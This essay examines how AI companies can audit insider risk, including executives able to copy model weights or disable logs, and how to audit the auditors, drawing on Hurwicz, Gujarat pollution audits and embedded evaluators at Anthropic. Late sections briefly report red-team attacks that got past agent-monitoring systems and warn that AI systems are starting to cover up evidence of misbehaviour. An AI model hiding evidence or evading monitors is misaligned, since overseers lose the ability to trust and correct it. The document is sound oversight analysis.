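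The guide defines insiders as employees or contractors with privileged access. A chief executive is usually an employee, but little of the proposed evidence would reveal whether she is a risk. Background checks at hiring rarely help with a founder. A count of people who can read the weights might leave her out, even though she can order someone else to read them. The guide also excludes harm that insiders could cause without using internal models, so an administrator who only switches off a log might not appear in the report.

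The company could fill much of this gap by reporting three more numbers for each kind of access: how many people can grant it, how many can grant it alone, and how many of the required approvers the chief executive can dismiss. Executives normally approve what a company sends to regulators, so they would also see the annex's description of the defences against them. To avoid this, the auditor could send the part about executives directly to the regulator and the board committee.

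### A model scope statement

A company that wants an audit of its leaders can ask for one, whatever scheme it uses for its other audits. The scope could read as follows:

1. The auditor will determine whether any one person, or any two people together, could copy model weights, secretly run a guardrail-free model, alter a model after testing, or switch off logs or monitoring.
2. This includes the chief executive, founders, directors, administrators and contractors. If someone can get an action done by giving an order, the auditor will treat that person as able to do it.
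3. The audit covers every system that holds weights, including research clusters, backups and laptops, and every system that can change who has access. The company will list each exclusion, the reason for it and who requested it.
4. The audit covers the past 12 months. The auditor will also record the live settings on at least four dates that she chooses without notice.
5. The auditor will take records directly from the systems and may interview any employee in private.
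6. The auditor's own access will be read-only and will expire after each task. She will not be able to read or copy weights.
7. Only the board's audit committee may narrow this scope. The auditor will report to the committee before executives see the findings, and will list any evidence that the company refused to provide.

Limiting the audit to one or two people keeps the first item realistic, because software can check every pair in a company of several thousand. If the company cannot include its cloud provider's staff, it should list them as an exclusion. The sixth item follows the principles in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which include least privilege and time-bound access for outside evaluators. The paper lists stolen credentials and access that persists among the risks of letting evaluators in. An auditor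 with broad permanent access would become another privileged insider.

### Tests for the auditor to run

The auditor can begin by comparing the list of accounts that can read the weights today, taken from the storage itself, with the list of approved requests. Every account on the first list should match an approved request. Copies of the access settings from earlier dates will show permissions that someone added and later removed.

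Next, the auditor sits beside the chief executive while she uses her own login to try to open the model weights, add herself to a group and shorten a log's retention period. All three attempts should fail, and someone outside her reporting line should receive an alert. The auditor should repeat the test with the account of the chief executive's assistant, which may have permissions that nobody thought to remove.

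These tests cover what the executive can do herself. To find out whether she could order someone else to do it, the auditor can arrange an improper order under supervision:

1. The audit committee authorizes the test in writing, and a lawyer checks that it is legal.
2. The auditor prepares a decoy file of random numbers that looks like model weights, and makes sure that no approval given during the test can release anything real.
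3. On a day the executive doesn't know in advance, the auditor gives her a script and the name of an engineer. The auditor then stays with her so that she can't warn anybody.
4. She tells the engineer that she needs a copy of the weights tonight for an urgent negotiation, and that there is no time for the usual approvals. If he refuses, she insists once and then asks one of his colleagues.
5. The auditor records what each of them did, whether the system would have let them comply, and whether anyone told the board's contact.
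6. The auditor explains the test to everyone involved that day. The company may not punish anyone who complied.

The second request shows whether one refusal is enough to stop her. If the first engineer rightly refuses but tells nobody, the company has a reporting problem. If an engineer agrees but the system blocks him, the technical control worked but the training failed.

Staff should know that such tests happen, but not when. An engineer can then easily refuse a real order by saying he assumed it was a test. But a dishonest leader could also claim that a real order is part of an audit and ask him to cooperate. The company can prevent this with a rule that no test ever requires anyone to complete a forbidden action, so that refusing is right whether or not the order is a test.

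An executive who follows a test script for ten minutes exerts much less pressure than one who threatens someone's job for a month. The auditor should therefore also find out what happened to people who have refused requests from senior colleagues. If two of the three engineers who refused last year have since lost their projects, other engineers will have noticed and may be less willing to refuse.

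The audit report should describe these results plainly enough for the committee to act on them, as in "Two of three engineers refused, and one told the board's contact within an hour," rather than "Management promotes a strong security culture."

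## Deciding who audits the auditors

An auditor who tests a chief executive's ability to obtain the model weights can leave a system out of the tests or soften a finding, perhaps because she hopes the company will hire her again. The board's audit committee can check her work, but its members may be the chief executive's friends, so somebody should check them too. Each overseer seems to need another, with no obvious end.

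The Roman poet Juvenal raised this problem when he asked who would guard the guards that a husband set over his wife. The economist Leonid Hurwicz contrasted Juvenal with Plato in his Nobel prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). A character in Plato's *Republic* calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz thought modern leaders clearly need oversight, but he also observed that people often enforce rules fairly well in practice, which would be impossible if every guard needed another guard.

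A small calculation suggests why a short chain can be enough. If an overseer with nobody above her has a 10% chance of being corrupt, and an honest overseer misses 20% of misconduct, she fails 28% of the time. Adding a similar overseer above her, so that she gets away with corruption only when the second overseer fails, lowers her failure rate to 22.2%. A third level lowers it to 21.8%, and infinitely many levels would lower it to 21.7%. Nearly all the remaining failures are honest mistakes, which a better first overseer would reduce more than a fourth overseer would.

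These invented figures apply only if the overseers are independent. If one executive can corrupt all of them together, the failure rate stays at 28% however many there are. The chain can therefore be short, but it has to reach someone the executive can't influence.

### Guards who watch each other

One way to avoid an endless chain of auditors is to have them watch each other in a circle. In Hurwicz's example, guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so every guard is watched. Hurwicz added the condition that the watching must make people behave truthfully.

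Collusion breaks that condition. Suppose a guard can steal something worth 10, loses 50 if someone reports him, and has a watcher who notices half of all thefts. If she reports what she notices, he loses an average of 25 per theft, more than the 10 he gains. If all three guards have agreed to keep quiet, he loses nothing. Both reporting and keeping quiet can last as habits, because a guard who departs from the shared habit alone may gain nothing. Hurwicz made a similar point about law in general: when everyone else breaks the rules, a normally law-abiding person may find that obeying them isn't worthwhile.

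Economists sometimes say that a Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can gain by changing only their own behaviour, enforces itself. Hurwicz disagreed, because the usual argument considers only the moves that the rules allow. He wanted to analyse the "true game", which also includes illegal moves. An auditor who looks only at properly filed access requests similarly overlooks access that breaks the rules.

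Rewarding a guard who exposes other guards' misconduct can help. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Senior judicial officials ended this with a sting operation that led to arrests and prosecutions. Hurwicz thought self-interest could reasonably explain why the officials acted, because the sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

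An AI company could have its security staff watch the administrators, its internal auditors watch the security staff, and the administrators report any misuse of the auditors' accounts. This would make it harder for any one group to act alone, but it would be much less effective against a chief executive who can dismiss people in all three.

### Evidence that anyone can verify

People don't have to trust an overseer if they can all check the evidence themselves. The ceremony for the internet's root key comes close to this, since ICANN films it and publishes the records. Hurwicz also pointed out that some rules need no human guard. His example was a device at a car park's exit that slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves the wrong way. Somebody still has to install the device, but drivers can see that it works.

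Publishing an AI company's access policy, alerts and logs would help thieves, so most public evidence is somebody's summary of private evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, a published assessment of the dangers from its models. METR, a nonprofit, had received answers to more than two dozen questions and a draft of an internal review. It found that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring, and tried to mark where its own conclusions did too. Readers can use those marks to see which claims they have to take on trust because they can't check the evidence.

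Some technical evidence might narrow the gap. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs came from a specific set of weights. The company said it had also begun signing all its internal token traffic (the pieces of text its models read and produce), which had already exposed one rare, harmless fault. If outsiders could check outputs against weights in this way, they could detect a company that showed auditors one model and used another, though the check wouldn't identify who had requested the outputs.

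### Auditors with opposed interests

A company can't easily fool several auditors with different incentives. For example, an insurer that must pay after a theft wants to find weak controls, while an auditor who hopes for another contract may prefer to overlook them. Differences between their reports show readers what to investigate.

Credit ratings provide some evidence that an auditor's interests affect the result. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

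Having several auditors helps much less if they all depend on the same funder. They may also depend on the company for access, even if they have their own donors. Auditors with opposing interests bring other risks. A competitor's experts would have a strong incentive to look for faults, but they might exaggerate what they found or share what they learned with their employer.

### A court, a legislature or the voters

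In a democracy, the chain of oversight can end with the public. Hurwicz argued that if voters throw out a corrupt official, the next one may behave honestly out of self-interest, knowing that the voters are willing to do it again. He also believed in "intervenors", his word for people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or respect to restrain others. He thought some judges were like this.

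Voters can't punish an override they never hear about, and regulators may not hear about it either. Regulators can also be captured, meaning they come to serve the companies they oversee, perhaps because they rely on those companies for expertise or hope to work for them later.

In October 2026, 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The News' *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists* reports that they argued voluntary commitments aren't enough and wanted a register of serious security incidents that would eventually be public. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, replied that the EU's AI Act was already sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems. A public register would give voters some of the information they lack. But the proposal is about containing models, so a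 chief executive's secret use of a model might never appear in the register.

A final authority can also set up an audit system that doesn't work, as a court in India did.

### How Gujarat made its auditors more honest

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial Indian state, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. To safeguard the audits, the court required auditors to get a new certificate every two years, made filing false reports grounds for losing it, and barred audit firms from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row.

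But the factories chose and paid their auditors. Duflo and colleagues found that a factory typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably inventing readings. The regulator believed the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement, so it hardly reviewed them.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories in two regions. They randomly placed 233 in the new system, while the other 240 continued as before. The new system made four changes:

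1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

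For comparison, the colleges also took repeat readings at some factories under the old system. There, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory met the pollution standard, and many of these were just under the limit. The new system lowered the rate of false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The difference held within audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year. The same firms therefore reported more honestly when their incentives changed, which is more encouraging than if the new system had only attracted better auditors.

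About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest factories had cut their emissions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those factories, so they had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped on their own. They also argued that the parts depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, for instance, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work despite the re-checks. Money raised for the study funded the central pool, so the results don't show who would pay for such a system permanently.

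In Gujarat, one level of re-checking by engineering colleges was enough for a large improvement, and nobody had to re-check the colleges. The colleges were outside the market they were checking, because the rules assigned them a different class of factory to audit. They were also measuring something physical that would still be there two weeks later. An AI company's permissions can change in a minute, so a second auditor needs a copy of the settings from when the first one looked. A company that faces no penalty for a bad report also has less reason to improve than Gujarat's factories had.

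### Inspecting the firms that audit company accounts

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks the auditors of public companies. Congress established this permanent body through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Although it is a private nonprofit, it can decide who may audit public companies, and it can investigate and fine auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members, and Congress oversees the SEC, so the board is indirectly accountable to voters.

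PCAOB inspectors review some of each firm's audits, publish their findings and calculate a deficiency rate, the share of reviewed audits in which the firm gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The rate is a useful measure of careless auditing, but it doesn't show how many companies' accounts are wrong, because a deficient audit may still have reached the right answer. It also doesn't represent audits in general, because the inspectors choose many of them for being risky. If the rate falls, the firms may have improved, or the inspectors may have chosen easier cases.

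The rate is also a limited test of honesty, because inspectors work largely from the auditor's own files, which may contain no trace of a question she chose not to ask. The engineers in Gujarat instead went back to the factory to repeat the tests. Anyone who inspects the auditors of AI companies should do both, reading the files to find careless work and repeating some of the tests on the company's systems to find false results.

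### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

AI companies have begun to let outside reviewers work inside them as embedded evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised this on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised similar access. On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting company Accenture as a partner. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic describes embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's, so that they can watch training, follow decisions about models and talk to staff. It also acknowledges that no standards exist for what they may see or how they should report it.

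Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch story, adds that Anthropic is encouraging its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues. Anthropic's other evaluators, including Accenture, still had more limited access and publication rights at that point.

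#### Who may publish

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR, in the top tier, has similar rights. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute a redaction publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

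These terms are better than what the companies first wanted. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. The terms also improve on those of METR's September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the summary of that assessment, although METR approved the final text. The right to dispute a redaction is probably the most valuable part, because it lets readers know that something is missing. But the arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could presumably end it after an unwelcome report.

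#### Who pays

Anthropic chose its auditor, Accenture, and pays it directly, just as Gujarat's factories chose and paid theirs. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes Anthropic's view that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", which would resemble the central pool in Gujarat. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

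METR takes no payment for its evaluations. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. AI companies do give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Those ties could influence METR even without payment, but they don't show that any particular finding is wrong.

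On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, a group of evaluators published an open letter about conflicts of interest, signed by more than 100 AI researchers. AFP reports that the letter set three minimum conditions for organisations that supply embedded evaluators. These organisations should not be owned or governed by AI companies, have other significant business with those companies, or accept payment that depends on their findings.

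Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with it the previous December, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion, so the firm as a whole hardly depends on one AI developer, but the people who run its Claude business do, and they could suffer if their colleagues at Faculty published something damaging. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that it will use other evaluators and that Accenture will work for other developers. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but could also give it a reason to want a reputation for being easy to work with.

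#### What six people can examine

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed METR's access but objected that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Krell replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. He works for a vendor, but his objection is sound because employee-level access gives six people a lot to read, and they also have to design their own tests.

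What an audit covers matters more for anyone worried about insiders. METR's list of publications up to 5 November 2026 includes reviews of automated research and of misaligned models, and tests of the systems that monitor agents. Judging by their titles, none of the publications reviews which administrators or executives can override access controls. An embedded evaluator might never examine that question unless her agreement includes it.

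### Anthropic's plan to search its own records

Anthropic also wants to use AI to look for misconduct. Under a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap called "eyes on everything", the company would keep comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders. The target date is 1 January 2027. When Anthropic updated the roadmap on 19 October 2026, it kept the goal and the date, and none of the listed updates reported progress on the goal.

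The public roadmap, which Anthropic has partly redacted, doesn't name who will control the searching AI. Whoever controls it will decide which behaviour counts as concerning, which accounts the search skips and who receives the results. If security staff who report to the chief executive control it, she could exempt her own account while using the system to watch everyone else. Each exemption from the search should therefore need consent from outside her reporting line, as with other exceptions to monitoring. An outside auditor could then test the system by planting a harmless imitation of misconduct under an executive's account and checking who is told about it.

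Searches like this also produce many false alarms. In a company with 4,000 staff, four of whom are misusing their access, an AI that flags 90% of the guilty and 1% of the innocent would flag about 44 people, about 40 of them innocent. Someone has to decide which cases to pursue, and a dishonest manager could drop a case against a friend.

Central records can also put honest employees at risk. A search that finds an engineer copying files could also find one who wrote to the auditor. METR's evaluators use Anthropic's hardware, so the records might cover the evaluators' conversations too. METR has proposed that AI developers allow private interviews with staff. These interviews should take place away from company devices and calendars.

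The records also need protection from the AI systems they describe. An October 2026 post on METR's list warns that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommends treating the tools that record their actions as critical to security. An agent that can edit the records could mislead both the AI that searches them and the auditor.

### The auditor as a privileged insider

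An auditor has to learn a great deal about a company's controls to judge whether they work. She may know who can approve access, which alerts nobody reads and where the company keeps its backups. This knowledge is just as useful to a thief even if the auditor can't change anything herself.

Two recent tests show how sensitive auditors' knowledge can be. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had done the same at OpenAI, also successfully. The tests gave the companies a chance to repair the faults, but until they did, a few outsiders knew how to get past monitoring at two of the leading AI companies.

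Attackers target auditors too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An auditor that works for several AI companies would be a particularly attractive target, because one break-in could reveal weaknesses at all of them.

### A design for auditing the auditors

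A company can combine the methods above so that no single auditor, executive or administrator controls the result. The most important decision is who chooses and pays the auditor. As in Gujarat, several AI companies could pay into a common fund that assigns auditors at random from a list of qualified candidates. This depends on the fund's managers being independent of the companies that finance it. A legislature could appoint the managers, but that would expose them to political pressure instead.

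#### Read-only rights

As in the model scope statement, the auditor should have read-only access and no access to the weights. The company can also divide the work so that no one person knows both the faults in the monitoring and how the weights' storage works. The company's own administrators set these limits, so a second auditor should confirm that the first can't write to anything. The arrangement still depends on auditors keeping what they read confidential.

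#### Logs held outside the company

A record of every change to access should go immediately to an organisation that the company's executives can't instruct. The company numbers the entries so that a missing one is noticeable. It also links them with hashes so that nobody can change an old entry undetected. It encrypts the entries before sending them and gives the key to the auditor, so the organisation storing the log can't read it. The auditor can read the log but can't delete anything from it.

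The auditor can test whether the outside copy of the log is complete by having engineers make harmless changes at random times and checking that each one appears in it. If somebody is suppressing a tenth of all entries, the chance that 30 test changes all arrive is about 4%. But an administrator who suppresses only her own entries would pass the test. Although the outside copy prevents later tampering, the auditor must still assume that the company's machines recorded events accurately.

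#### Rotation

Replacing a third of the audit team each year would limit friendships with the company's staff while keeping most of the team's knowledge. Rotation is weak on its own. Gujarat already had its three-year limit when 29% of readings were false passes, because factories could still choose each new auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making US companies change auditors, but that Sarbanes-Oxley didn't require it. Rotation works only if there are enough competent auditors and the new ones don't depend on the company in the same way. Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, so these conditions may not be met for some years.

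#### Random re-checks

A second organisation should repeat a random fifth of the first auditor's tests, using copies of the settings from the time of the original test and without seeing the original results. An auditor who invented ten results would have an 11% chance that none of them was re-checked. Repeating tests can't show whether the first auditor chose the right ones, so the second organisation should also add a few of its own. The first could re-check some of the second's work in turn, which would create a small version of Hurwicz's circle if the two had different funders.

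#### Protected reporting channels

Employees need a way to reach the auditor that the company can't monitor. The auditor's staff also need a confidential way to report concerns, in case a junior evaluator sees her manager remove a finding to please the client. Both channels should also reach someone outside both organizations, such as a regulator. The company and the audit firm should agree in advance not to punish anyone who uses these channels in good faith, even if the suspicion is mistaken.

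A reporting channel works only if the person receiving the reports has the power to act and is willing to use it. Hurwicz called such a person an intervenor, and believed that intervenors may be rare but do exist.
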